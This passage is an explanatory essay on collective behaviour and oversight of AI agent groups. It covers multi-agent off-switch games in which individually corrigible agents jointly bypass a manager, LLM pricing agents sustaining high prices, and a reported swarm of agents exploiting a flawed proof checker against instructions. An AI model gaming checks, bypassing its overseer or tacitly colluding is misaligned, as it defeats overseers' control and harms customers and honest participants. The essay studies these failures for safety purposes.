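With only 24 agents, early luck can decide which name wins. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), Flint, Aiello and colleagues studied larger groups by first measuring how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history. They then used these probabilities to simulate groups without running the model for every choice. The simulations gave results similar to those from groups of real language-model agents.

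Experiments with four models on 11 pairs of words, some of them socially sensitive, found that interaction could strengthen an individual preference, create one or reverse it. For example, individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more preferred "gay". Groups of different models could also settle on opposite words from almost the same starting point. Given "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

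As groups grew, their choices became more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups settling on "African" rose from 63 per cent to 72, 98 and 100 per cent as group size increased. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In a small group, a word that gets an early lead by chance can take over before the agents' habits have much effect. Chance matters less in a large group because it averages out.

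For very large groups, one equation replaces the simulation:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents whose recent history is k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with history i will have history k after meeting an agent with history j. The first term represents agents leaving history k, and the sum represents agents arriving at it. The equation doesn't include which agent has which history, so it is the kind of simple description that Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for.

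The equation also accounts for some groups that never agreed. Large groups of Llama agents choosing between "old" and "young", or "less" and "more", stayed mixed, and the equation has mixed solutions in those cases. In this setting an outsider can predict a group of 10,000 better than a group of ten, although the agents in the larger group know no more about their group. However, the setting favours prediction because the agents are identical, meet at random and have only two words to choose from.

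### A thousand agents with nothing to gain

Agents in the naming game earned points for matching. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) removed the reward in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* and found that large groups could still agree. *Science Advances* published their study in 2026.

Each group began with its agents evenly split between two options. The options had meaningless names such as k and z, and the researchers kept swapping the names at random to cancel out any preference for one letter. At each step they picked one agent, showed it a list of each other agent's option, and asked it to choose one. The agents had no memory of earlier steps, no leader and no instruction to agree. The study covered ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families.

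For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, one formula fitted the choices well:

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

P(m) is the probability that an agent picks the first option, and m is that option's lead, calculated as its supporters minus the other side's, divided by the size of the group. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force, and it measures how strongly agents follow the majority. Suppose 60 per cent of the group supports the first option, so m is 0.2. If β is 2, the next agent picks that option with probability 69 per cent, and the lead tends to grow. If β is 0.5, the probability is only 55 per cent, and the lead tends to shrink. A small lead tends to grow only when β is above 1.

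Complete agreement requires a stronger pull. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent with a β of 2 picks the other option about 1.8 per cent of the time. That means about one dissenter in a group of 50 and 18 in a group of 1,000. To reach full agreement in a reasonable time, a group of N agents needs a β above roughly (ln N)/2, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also fell as the group grew, which made agreement even harder.

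These two effects give each model a maximum group size, beyond which the time needed to agree grows exponentially. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this maximum at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The majority force for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tested. The evidence at that size is limited, because GPT-4 Turbo's time to agree comes from a single run.

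These agents could see everyone's current choice, so a partial view was not what kept them from understanding the group. But they couldn't see how the choices had changed, and the task didn't require them to think about that. Öz (2026) notes in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the findings do not show that the agents understood one another or meant to cooperate.

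De Marzo told Öz that individually aligned agents can settle into "collectively misaligned states purely through conformity". The experiment gives some reason to worry, but none of its agents had a good reason to resist the majority. When the researchers named the options "yes" and "no", the models favoured "yes" so strongly that the formula no longer fitted. Conformity may be weaker, or at least harder to predict, when agents already favour one answer.

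### Information that no single member carries

A staircase lamp with a switch at each end may be lit only when exactly one switch is up. The position of one switch then gives you no information about whether the lamp is on, but the two positions together determine it. Information theorists call this *synergy*. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Christoph Riedl uses synergy to test whether a group of agents is more than a collection of separate ones.

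One of his measures is:

S = I(V_now; V_next) − Σ_k I(X_k,now; V_next)

V is a quantity that describes the whole group, and X_k is what agent k does. I(A; B), the mutual information, is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. S is positive if the group's present state predicts its next state better than the sum of all the agents' separate contributions. The measure can miss real synergy because the sum counts information twice if two agents both provide it.

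Riedl applied this and related measures to a guessing game. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each named a whole number, and the total had to match a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They didn't know the others' guesses or how many agents there were. Agents that all react the same way overshoot together, and ten equal whole numbers can add up only to a multiple of ten. To succeed reliably, the agents have to find different roles without talking.

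He ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona, with details such as a name, occupation and personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

Riedl found synergy under all three prompts when he analysed the groups together. When he tested each group separately, only about 3.5 per cent showed significant synergy at the 5 per cent level on the main measure, no more than chance would produce. The result is therefore better evidence about the whole set of groups than about any one of them.

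The prompts had a clearer effect on how the agents worked together. Personas made agents behave more differently from one another, and the instruction to think about others increased these differences. The combined guesses of three agents contained information about how far the next total would miss the target only when the agents had that instruction. Most of this information was already in the guesses of the best pair among the three, which suggests that the agents were mainly adjusting to the same feedback, not forming elaborate teams.

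The success rate did not differ significantly between the prompts, so better-organised groups were not clearly better at the game. The agents' explanations would have been a poor guide to what their group was doing. For example, one agent cited its experience of corralling cattle to justify a guess near the middle.

Riedl warns against taking synergy as a sign of sophisticated thought or consciousness. Synergy describes how the parts of a system relate to the whole, and very simple systems can have it. The staircase lamp and its switches are an example, even though the switches have no understanding of the lamp.

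### What an observer with records can see

Some of what members miss would be obvious if they talked to each other. If the agents in Riedl's game had shared their guesses, they could have added them up and found the target quickly. The total was what logicians call distributed knowledge, and an observer with a record of every guess could have calculated it.

Other facts are missing from the members' pooled information too. If all the agents in a Llama 3.1 naming game had compared their histories, they would have learned which letter was winning, but not that groups like theirs nearly always choose M. An observer with a complete record of that one run couldn't have learned this either. Finding it out takes repeated runs with the same model, or tests of how the model responds to histories that this group never had.

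A market that Anthropic ran in December 2025 shows why such comparisons matter. As Baronchelli describes it, Claude agents traded belongings for 69 employees. In some runs, each person was randomly assigned a stronger or a weaker model. People with the stronger model got better prices, but those with the weaker one rated their deals as almost equally fair and did not notice their disadvantage. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $38 with the weaker agent and $65 with the stronger one.

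The employees might have noticed the pattern if they had compared prices and known which model each of them had. But they could not have seen what a different agent would have got for the same bike. Anthropic could, because it ran the market more than once, which regulators of real markets can rarely do.

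## How members who can each be controlled form a group that cannot

An overseer who understands what a group is doing may still be unable to stop it. If the members are AI agents, the overseer could switch them off one by one, provided that each agent allows it. Game theorists have worked out when a single agent would allow this, and why an agent that would allow it when alone may not when it is part of a group.

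### One agent and an off switch

Suppose an AI agent can take an action that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the person it works for. The person knows which, but the agent doesn't. The agent wants whatever is best for the person and has three options:

- It can act without asking, which has an expected payoff of half of 10 minus half of 6, or 2.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
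- It can wait. The person then approves the action if it is worth 10 and switches the agent off if it is worth −6, so the expected payoff is half of 10, or 5.

Waiting is best because the agent learns something from the person's decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves that an agent never does worse by deferring to a person who always chooses correctly, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. An agent that is already certain whether the action is good gains nothing by waiting.

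People make mistakes, which weakens the argument. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 5 − 8e, so the agent should still wait as long as the person is wrong less than 37.5 per cent of the time. A more confident agent should tolerate fewer mistakes. If it is 95 per cent sure that the action is worth +10, it should wait only if the person is wrong less than about 3 per cent of the time. Not waiting is sometimes reasonable. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer its passenger an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. If the person is fallible, an agent will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

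### Two agents and one manager

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends the off-switch game to several agents with one overseer. Each agent has its own action and chooses whether to act, wait or switch off. The agents choose at the same time and cannot talk to each other. The overseer knows the true payoffs but sometimes errs, mostly when little is at stake. In the paper's example, the overseer would approve an action worth −1 about 27 per cent of the time, but one worth −3 only 5 per cent.

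An agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others are switched off. The group is corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium and no equilibrium includes an agent that would do worse by waiting.

The example is a firm with two advertising campaigns, each run by an agent, and a marketing manager who can stop either one. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40 per cent of the budget and the second 60 per cent, so the joint payoff is 0.4 times what the first would earn alone plus 0.6 times what the second would. Both agents want the firm to make money, but each expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what they expect from each combination of choices, with agent 1's figure first.

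| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

With the other agent switched off, each agent prefers waiting (0.49) to launching its campaign without asking (0.48), so both are individually corrigible. If both are switched on and waiting, agent 1 expects 0.39 but could get 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 would then expect 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too, which leaves agent 1 with −0.10. Both agents would do better if both waited, but an agent that returned to waiting alone would do worse, with agent 1 falling to −0.18 and agent 2 to 0.03. Both launching is the only equilibrium in which neither agent chooses at random.

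Agent 1 thinks the worst result would be for agent 2's campaign to run alone, and if it waits, a fallible manager could choose that. Agent 2 has the same worry about agent 1's campaign. Neither waits, so the manager loses control of both campaigns for the game's single round. The agents are not hostile to the manager. Each agent's wish to make money for the firm explains its choice, so we need not assume that the pair has a goal of escaping oversight.

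### When agents stay corrigible together

Whether individually corrigible agents are also corrigible as a group depends on how their actions combine. Agrawal and colleagues proved that they are, for any number of agents, if the payoff from several actions is the sum of their separate payoffs. One agent's action then adds the same amount to the payoff of each of another agent's options, so it doesn't affect which option is best.

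For other cases, they give a test based on an agent's marginal contribution, the difference its action makes when the other agent is already acting. If μ is the expected value of that contribution, σ its standard deviation and β a measure of how error-prone the person is, the agent will wait only if

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

An agent on its own follows the same rule, but with the payoff of its action instead of the marginal contribution. When σ and β both equal 1, it waits if its expected payoff is between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose two actions together earn a bonus of 0.15 beyond their separate payoffs. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own action would wait if it were alone, but if another agent is acting, it expects to contribute 0.55, so it acts.

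Agrawal and colleagues conclude that group corrigibility is fragile because even small departures from simple addition can break it. However, a small departure changes the behaviour only of agents already close to the threshold. In the bonus example, these are agents whose expected payoff is between 0.35 and 0.5. The advertising agents, at 0.48, are also close to the threshold, but agents further from it can fail too. By the same test, both agents acting is an equilibrium whenever each expects its own campaign to earn more than 0.3 and the other campaign to lose as much.

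The result also assumes that the manager sometimes makes mistakes, since otherwise neither agent could lose by waiting, and that the agents can bypass the manager, which engineers may be able to prevent. The most questionable assumption is that each agent knows the other's estimates but doesn't revise its own. Two agents with the same aim and equally good information should probably take their disagreement as a sign that both are overconfident. If they averaged their estimates, each would expect no net gain from either campaign and would do best by waiting.

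Real agents may be more or less stubborn than this, and Agrawal and colleagues did not test any. An earlier model suggests that how real agents behave could be hard to predict. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) studied two agents that could each choose between two actions or let a person choose for them. When the agents were unsure whether their interests conflicted, in some cases an agent asked for supervision more often as the person became *less* rational.

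### Why nobody changes course alone

The advertising agents are in a kind of trap that people also fall into. Everyone would prefer a different outcome, but no one can reach it alone, and whoever tries ends up worse off. Each member may be reasonable and well informed, and even understand the trap perfectly.

A group can escape a bad outcome more easily if the better outcome would last once the group reached it. In an earlier version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries whose AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait for human approval, each country gets a payoff of 6, and if both act at once, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. There are two equilibria, one where both wait and one where both act. If p is the probability that the other system acts, waiting is worth 6 − 4p and acting is worth 4 − p, so a system does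 better by waiting unless it thinks p is more than two-thirds. The countries therefore need only convince each other that they will wait, perhaps over a hotline, because neither would then gain by breaking its word.

A small penalty of 0.1 for launching without approval would make waiting the best choice for each advertising agent, whatever the other did. A promise would not be enough, because agent 1 would still gain 0.02 by breaking it. With the penalty, the manager could regain control without either agent becoming more obedient or less sure of itself, as long as someone calculated the penalty needed and enforced it.

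### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Something similar can keep prices high, though here the sellers benefit. Suppose two shops each earn $100 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $150 that day. The other then cuts its price too, and both earn $60 a day until the price war ends. The first shop gains $50 from undercutting and then loses $40 a day, so it ends up worse off if the price war lasts two days or more. Neither shop gains by changing course alone, but their customers would prefer lower prices. Economists call this tacit collusion when firms do it without an agreement. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so tacit collusion is hard to prosecute.

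Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple learning programs could arrive at this without any instruction to collude. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table with an estimate of how much each price will earn in each situation, counting future profits as well as today's. After each period it updates one entry:

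new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly the program learns and δ sets how much weight it gives future profits. If α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the old estimate is 100, the profit is 5 and the best estimate for the next situation is 110, the new estimate is about 101.4. The programs could choose among 15 prices, and a situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so each table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The programs tried prices at random at first and gradually settled on those that had worked best.

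Two such programs competed in a simulated market until their strategies stopped changing. Their profits were then 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. If one program cut its price, the other punished it with cuts of its own, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

High prices alone would not have proved collusion, because programs that had failed to learn the market might also charge too much. So Calvano and colleagues made the programs put little weight on future profits, which made punishment pointless. Profits then fell most of the way to the competitive level. They also fell when the programs could not remember past prices. At one of the main settings, each program's strategy was the best possible reply to the other's in about half the runs, and it was usually close in the rest.

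This early result is less alarming than it looks, because at a typical setting the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle. Even if they set a price every minute, that would take 19 months, though prices began to rise much earlier. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports that later researchers found the result depends on how much the programs experiment, how the market works and whether the sellers use the same program.

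### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need that training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents sell competing products for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or that the competitor was also an AI. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

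The researchers tried two versions of the instructions. One repeated that profit was the priority, and the other pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first brought profits close to a monopolist's. A firm could easily choose that wording without knowing its effect.

The agents' notes suggested a concern about price wars. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to an early point in each run and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price was higher than in the original run by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. Since both changes erased the agent's other notes, the opposite effects are good evidence that the content of the sentence affected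 the price.

The evidence for actual punishment is weaker because the agents responded only mildly to price cuts. Under the first set of instructions, a $1 cut by one agent was followed by a cut of about 10 cents by the other in the next period. Under the second set, the other agent's cut was only 2 cents. The agents may have kept prices high more because they expected a price war than because one would have followed.

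The problem persisted with a newer model. When Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the first set of instructions, the average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. Profits were about 43 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

The newest results show that the way a firm sets up its agent affects prices, as do the model and the instructions. Bichler and colleagues studied a harsher market, where products are identical and the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Most ordinary learning programs ended up pricing close to cost, though some took millions of periods. Language-model agents that saw a full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every period kept prices high. But when agents saw only summaries of their own profits and set a range of prices for the next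 25 periods, competition pushed prices down towards cost. An agent of the first kind could also keep prices up in a mixed market by holding a high price that its rival learned to undercut only slightly, and occasionally cutting its own price to win back some sales.

Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. They also show why firms might still adopt these agents, which learned faster than ordinary pricing programs and earned more against them. This advantage largely disappeared against programs that could calculate what every possible price would have earned.

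Every firm in these experiments kept control of its own prices, since it could have switched off its agent or set a price by hand at any time, but customers lost the protection of competition for as long as the agents were running. A regulator would struggle to restore that protection, because the firms had made no agreement and inspecting the model and its instructions might not reveal the problem. The firms might not know about the problem either. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, they received an assurance that it would not.

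The two sellers have something like a shared goal, since both benefit from high joint profits. A strict test would change their costs or customers and check whether their prices moved as a single monopolist's would. The existing results match a monopolist's behaviour only roughly. Some of the GPT-4 pairs charged more than a monopolist would, which reduced their joint profit, and the GPT-5.2 pairs earned much less than a monopolist would. Each agent's attempt to maximise its own long-run profit may be enough to explain these results.

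### Feedback faster than supervision

High prices can last for months, so a firm or regulator has time to notice them. Other groups go out of control before anyone can react. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used programs that set each seller's price based on the other's. Baronchelli recounts that a biologist found an out-of-print textbook on flies listed at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping. If one program charged 30 per cent more than the other each round, and the other then matched it, a $50 book would cost more than $23 million after only 50 rounds.

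Neither bookseller lost much, because nobody had to buy the book, but the example shows why control depends on timing. Suppose a disturbance grows by 10 per cent each time a group's members react to one another. After a minute, it is only 10 per cent larger if they react once a minute, but about 300 times larger if they react once a second. In the second case, someone who steps in after a minute may be too late, even if they understand the problem and have an off switch that works.

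### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, this kind of feedback hit US financial markets. Share prices, already down more than 4 per cent on worries about Greek debt, fell another 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly, according to the summary of the official report reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). Many individual shares and funds fell by 5, 10 or even 15 per cent. More than 300 traded at prices over 60 per cent away from their values moments before, some at a penny or less.

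In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traced the fall to one large order. At 2:32 pm, an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. Mother Jones (2010) identifies the firm as Waddell & Reed of Kansas.

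The firm left the selling to a program. The program's target each minute was 9 per cent of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next was 1,800, and if trading rose to 60,000, its target rose to 5,400. Such a rule is sensible when heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. But traders who buy contracts and resell them seconds later also add to the total, so the program could speed up just as real buyers became scarce.

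By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Longer-term investors as a group had sold about 80,000 and bought only 50,000, which left the other 30,000 to short-term traders who did not want to hold them for long. Meanwhile, standing orders to buy SPY, a large fund that follows the same index, had fallen to a quarter of their morning level.

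The order made up only 1.3 per cent of the 5.7 million E-Mini contracts traded that day. Its effect depended on how other traders reacted, especially high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used records of individual trades to study the high-frequency traders. They concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by competing with slower traders for immediate trades. In a later version, Kirilenko and colleagues report that the high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change as prices fell. Their programs could therefore contribute to the crash without malfunctioning or trading differently from usual.

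At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover. The original program kept selling until 2:51 as prices rose, so the recovery did not depend on stopping it. The pause probably broke the feedback, though a single crash cannot show what would have happened without the pause. It did not fix a second shortage of buyers, in individual shares, which had begun at about 2:45.

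Off switches on the individual trading programs would not have been a good substitute for the exchange's power to stop everyone together, which no trader had. A trader could limit their own losses by switching off a program, but if the program had been buying, the market lost a buyer. If many traders did this at once, prices would fall further.

Traders and regulators lost control of the E-Mini's price for at most the 13 minutes between the start of the order and the pause, and the steepest part of the fall lasted only a few minutes. The wider market took about half an hour to fall and largely recover. The selling firm wanted protection and the fast traders wanted small, quick profits, and these aims and their programs' rules are enough to explain the crash. Nothing suggests that the market itself had a goal. If the programs' rules stayed fixed throughout, the proof by Jørgensen and colleagues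 also suggests that the traders were at most a trivial collective agent.

The safeguard worked without anyone having to understand why prices were falling. The regulators published their explanation on 30 September, almost five months later.

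## How leaderless groups can be steered from inside and outside

During the Flash Crash, the exchange could pause every trader at once. Many leaderless groups can't be paused this way, but members and outsiders can still influence them. On a road, one car that holds a steady speed can help traffic flow more smoothly. A diversion changes where the traffic goes, and a closed barrier stops it. People who can influence a group in one of these ways may not be able to do so in the others. For example, they may find it easy to steer the group but hard to stop it.

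### A few animals that know the way

When a school of fish or a swarm of bees travels, often only a few members know where the food or the new nest is. Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2005), in *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move*, note that about 5 per cent of a honeybee swarm can guide the rest to a new nest site. They built a computer model in which the informed animals do not signal and the others do not recognise them, to test whether either is necessary.

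Every simulated animal turns away from neighbours that are too close. If none is too close, it moves towards the neighbours within range and lines up with them. Informed animals also have a preferred direction, which they combine with the influence of their neighbours:

new direction = (s + ωg) / |s + ωg|

Here s is an arrow of length 1 in the direction the neighbours draw the animal, and g is an arrow of length 1 in the animal's preferred direction. The weight ω sets how strongly the animal favours its own preference. If a fish's neighbours draw it north and it prefers to go east, it heads about 27 degrees east of north when ω is 0.5, 45 degrees when ω is 1, and 63 degrees when ω is 2.

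The informed animals guided the group, and larger groups needed a smaller share of them. In a group of 50 with five informed animals, pulling harder (a higher ω) made the group's direction more accurate but also made the group more likely to split. With only one informed animal, or with ten or more, ω had much less effect on accuracy.

Couzin and colleagues gave five animals in a group of 100 one preferred direction and another five a different one. The group took the average if the two directions were similar and picked one of them at random if they were far apart. When six animals preferred one direction and five the other, the group generally followed the six if the directions differed enough, although no animal could count the supporters of each direction or even tell which animals had a preference.

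The informed animals can choose the group's destination because the others want to stay together and don't mind where they go. But the informed animals can't stop the group, because every animal in the model moves at a constant speed. If the informed animals lost their preference, the group would keep moving in a random direction.

An outsider could use the same mechanism by training a few fish and letting the rest of the school follow them. The model's rules are simple, but in earlier experiments with real fish, a few informed individuals could also influence where a shoal fed.

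### How many people it takes to change a convention

People following a convention have more reason to resist than fish with no preference, because anyone who abandons the convention alone is worse off. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured how large a committed minority must be to overcome this resistance.

Researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly chosen pairs saw a picture of a face and each person typed a name for it. The pair earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own games and did not know how large the group was. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who kept using a different name.

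The attempts failed in all five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the group. By the final round, only 6 per cent of the other participants in those groups were using the new name on average. In the other five groups, between 72 and 100 per cent of the other participants adopted the new name when confederates made up 25 to 27 per cent of the group, and all of them did at 31 per cent. In one pair of groups, adding a single confederate was enough to turn a failed attempt into a successful one.

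A simple model explains why the change is so sudden. Each person remembers roughly the last 12 games and picks the name that would have earned the most. Suppose everyone except the committed minority still uses the old name. If the minority is 15 per cent of the group, the chance that at least seven of someone's last 12 partners used the new name is about 0.07 per cent. At 25 per cent, the chance is 1.4 per cent, about 20 times higher. Anyone who switches makes the new name more common, and above a certain threshold people switch faster than they switch back. People with shorter memories are more easily swayed by a run of unusual partners, so their threshold is lower.

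The model correctly predicted 80 per cent of participants' choices, and its predicted threshold for very large groups is about 24.3 per cent. Centola and colleagues don't expect a 25 per cent threshold to apply everywhere. They tested only ten groups, and the participants had no emotional attachment to the names. When language-model agents played a similar game, the share needed varied widely with the language model and the convention.

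The confederates had no authority over the group, but they chose which name it would use. Leaving the group with no convention would have been much harder, since participants earned money only by matching. Because the confederates came from outside, the experiment shows how an overseer, or someone with worse intentions, could change a group by adding members to it. Centola and colleagues mention research arguing that the Chinese government has rewarded people for anonymously joining online conversations and shifting them towards national pride and away from grievances.

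### Counting the members to control

Engineers have studied a more demanding kind of control, in which a controller can put every member of a group into any chosen state. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011) showed in *Controllability of complex networks* how to count the members that the controller must drive directly. The method needs a map of who influences whom, but not the strength of each influence.

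It assumes that each member's state changes at a rate equal to a weighted sum of the states of the members that influence it, plus any signal from outside. On the map, an arrow runs from each member to every member it influences. A *matching* is a set of these arrows in which no two start at the same member and no two end at the same member. The number of drivers, meaning members that each need a separate signal, is

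N_D = max(N − M, 1)

where N is the number of members and M is the number of arrows in the largest possible matching. The table applies this to three networks with four members.

| Network | Arrows | Largest matching | Drivers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | A→B, B→C, C→D | 3 | 1 |
| Star | A→B, A→C, A→D | 1 | 3 |
| Ring | A→B, B→C, C→D, D→A | 4 | 1 |

In the star, a signal to A reaches everyone but cannot control each member independently. B and C change only in response to A, so if B responds twice as strongly as C, it will always move twice as far. The controller therefore needs separate signals for A and two of the other members. In the chain, each member responds to a different one, so a suitable signal to A is enough to control all four.

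Cars following one another round a circular track form a ring, because each driver reacts mainly to the car ahead. By this count a controller needs only one car, which fits Stern and colleagues' finding that a single car could smooth out a jam. Smoothing traffic is also much easier than putting every car in a chosen position at a chosen speed. Liu and Barabási (2015), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, point out that a controller with such a limited aim generally needs to steer fewer members of the network directly.

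Liu, Slotine and Barabási found that the hardest networks to control are sparse ones in which some members have many more connections than others. They also found that the drivers, the members a controller must steer directly to control the whole network, tend not to be the best-connected ones. For example, a regulator that controlled the few most connected banks might influence all the others without being able to control each one separately.

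### Whether the count means anything

*Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, by Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), accepts the mathematics but challenges the assumption, made in the examples above, that a member's state stays the same unless another member or an outside signal changes it. In most real systems, a member's state also changes on its own. A neuron's activity returns to its usual level when nothing stimulates it, and molecules in a cell break down over time.

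An arrow from a member to itself can represent its tendency to return to normal. If every member has such an arrow, these arrows alone make a matching of size N, because no two share a start or an end. The formula then gives one driver for a network of any shape. In the star, B might return to normal quickly and C slowly. An early signal through A would have faded from B by the end but not from C, while a late signal would still affect both. By combining early and late signals, the controller can set B and C separately.

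Cowan and colleagues call the conclusion that every network is easy to control "neither reasonable nor practical" and use it to argue against applying the method to real networks in this way. The term "one driver" can also be misleading. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) notes that when every member has an arrow to itself, the method may require connecting the single driver's signal to all of them. Cowan and colleagues show that the signal needs to be connected only to enough members for the arrows to carry it to everyone else, which in the star means only A.

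Liu and Barabási reply that the result depends on how much members differ. If all members return to normal at the same rate, the network needs as many drivers as it would if none of them returned to normal. B and C would again move in lockstep, and the star would again need three drivers. Copies of one AI model might be closer to this case than the species in a food web, although language-model agents are unlikely to follow linear equations.

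Steering a network through only a few drivers may also take enormous effort. Liu and Barabási report that the effort needed to push a network in its most difficult direction grows roughly as e^(N/N_D), where N is the number of members and N_D the number of drivers. In a network of 100 members, doubling the drivers from ten to 20 reduces this from e^10 to e^5, or by a factor of about 150. With a single driver, the effort grows to e^100. A group that is mathematically controllable can therefore be impossible to control in practice.

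### A hundred agents and a flawed checker

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, published by Google DeepMind in September 2026, describes an experiment in which some members of a group of AI agents noticed a problem and tried to stop it. According to Clark, in *Import AI 472*, the researchers asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to work on 71 mathematical problems, ranging from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library of accepted proofs. The researchers told the agents to produce genuine proofs and warned that any agent that tried to get round the checker would receive no credit.

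In the first 57 minutes, the agents correctly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. Over the next 27 minutes, the exploit spread through the library and private messages, and the checker accepted false solutions to the other 34 problems. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the same behaviour appeared in other independent runs.

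Only 14 per cent of the swarm used the exploit to cheat, 9 per cent without hesitation and 5 per cent after first refusing. Another 24 per cent objected, and 62 per cent never noticed. The cheats didn't need to persuade the majority, because a problem closed to everyone as soon as the checker accepted an answer. Many of the unaware agents were still working on real proofs when the problems ran out.

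The objectors made up nearly a quarter of the swarm, close to the share that changed the naming conventions in Centola's experiment. But a name is useful only if other people use it too, while cheating benefited an agent whatever the others did. An objector could refuse to cheat and persuade others to do the same, but a few remaining cheats could still take every problem.

The agents that changed their minds had seen others cheat without punishment. Clark reports that some decided the warning in their instructions was a bluff. Others had repeatedly lost problems to cheaters while working on genuine proofs.

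The objectors tried several ways to stop the cheating. One, prover-beta, warned other agents privately, filed formal complaints and refused to do more proofs until the organisers restored the integrity of the contest. Another, prover-rho, confirmed that the flaw was real but didn't use it to claim any problems. It posted a public warning, reported the flaw and left. A third demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems. Several objectors proposed technical repairs, as did some agents that had cheated.

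The agents' attempts to stop the cheating failed because they couldn't enforce the rules. Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, explains that they couldn't remove false proofs, block another agent, reopen a problem or impose a penalty. They could complain to the organisers, but nobody read the complaints during the run. Prover-beta's boycott may have slightly helped the cheats by leaving them with one fewer competitor.

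Some members of the swarm therefore understood what was going wrong but couldn't stop it, while the researchers, who could presumably have ended the run, didn't know that they needed to. This failure of control is much easier to fix than one in which nobody understands the group or can switch it off. Someone reading the complaints might have had time to act within 27 minutes. An automatic pause after several complaints, like the one that halted trading in the Flash Crash, would have given them longer, but the cheats could also have used it to disrupt honest work by filing false complaints.

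### Rules that members help to make

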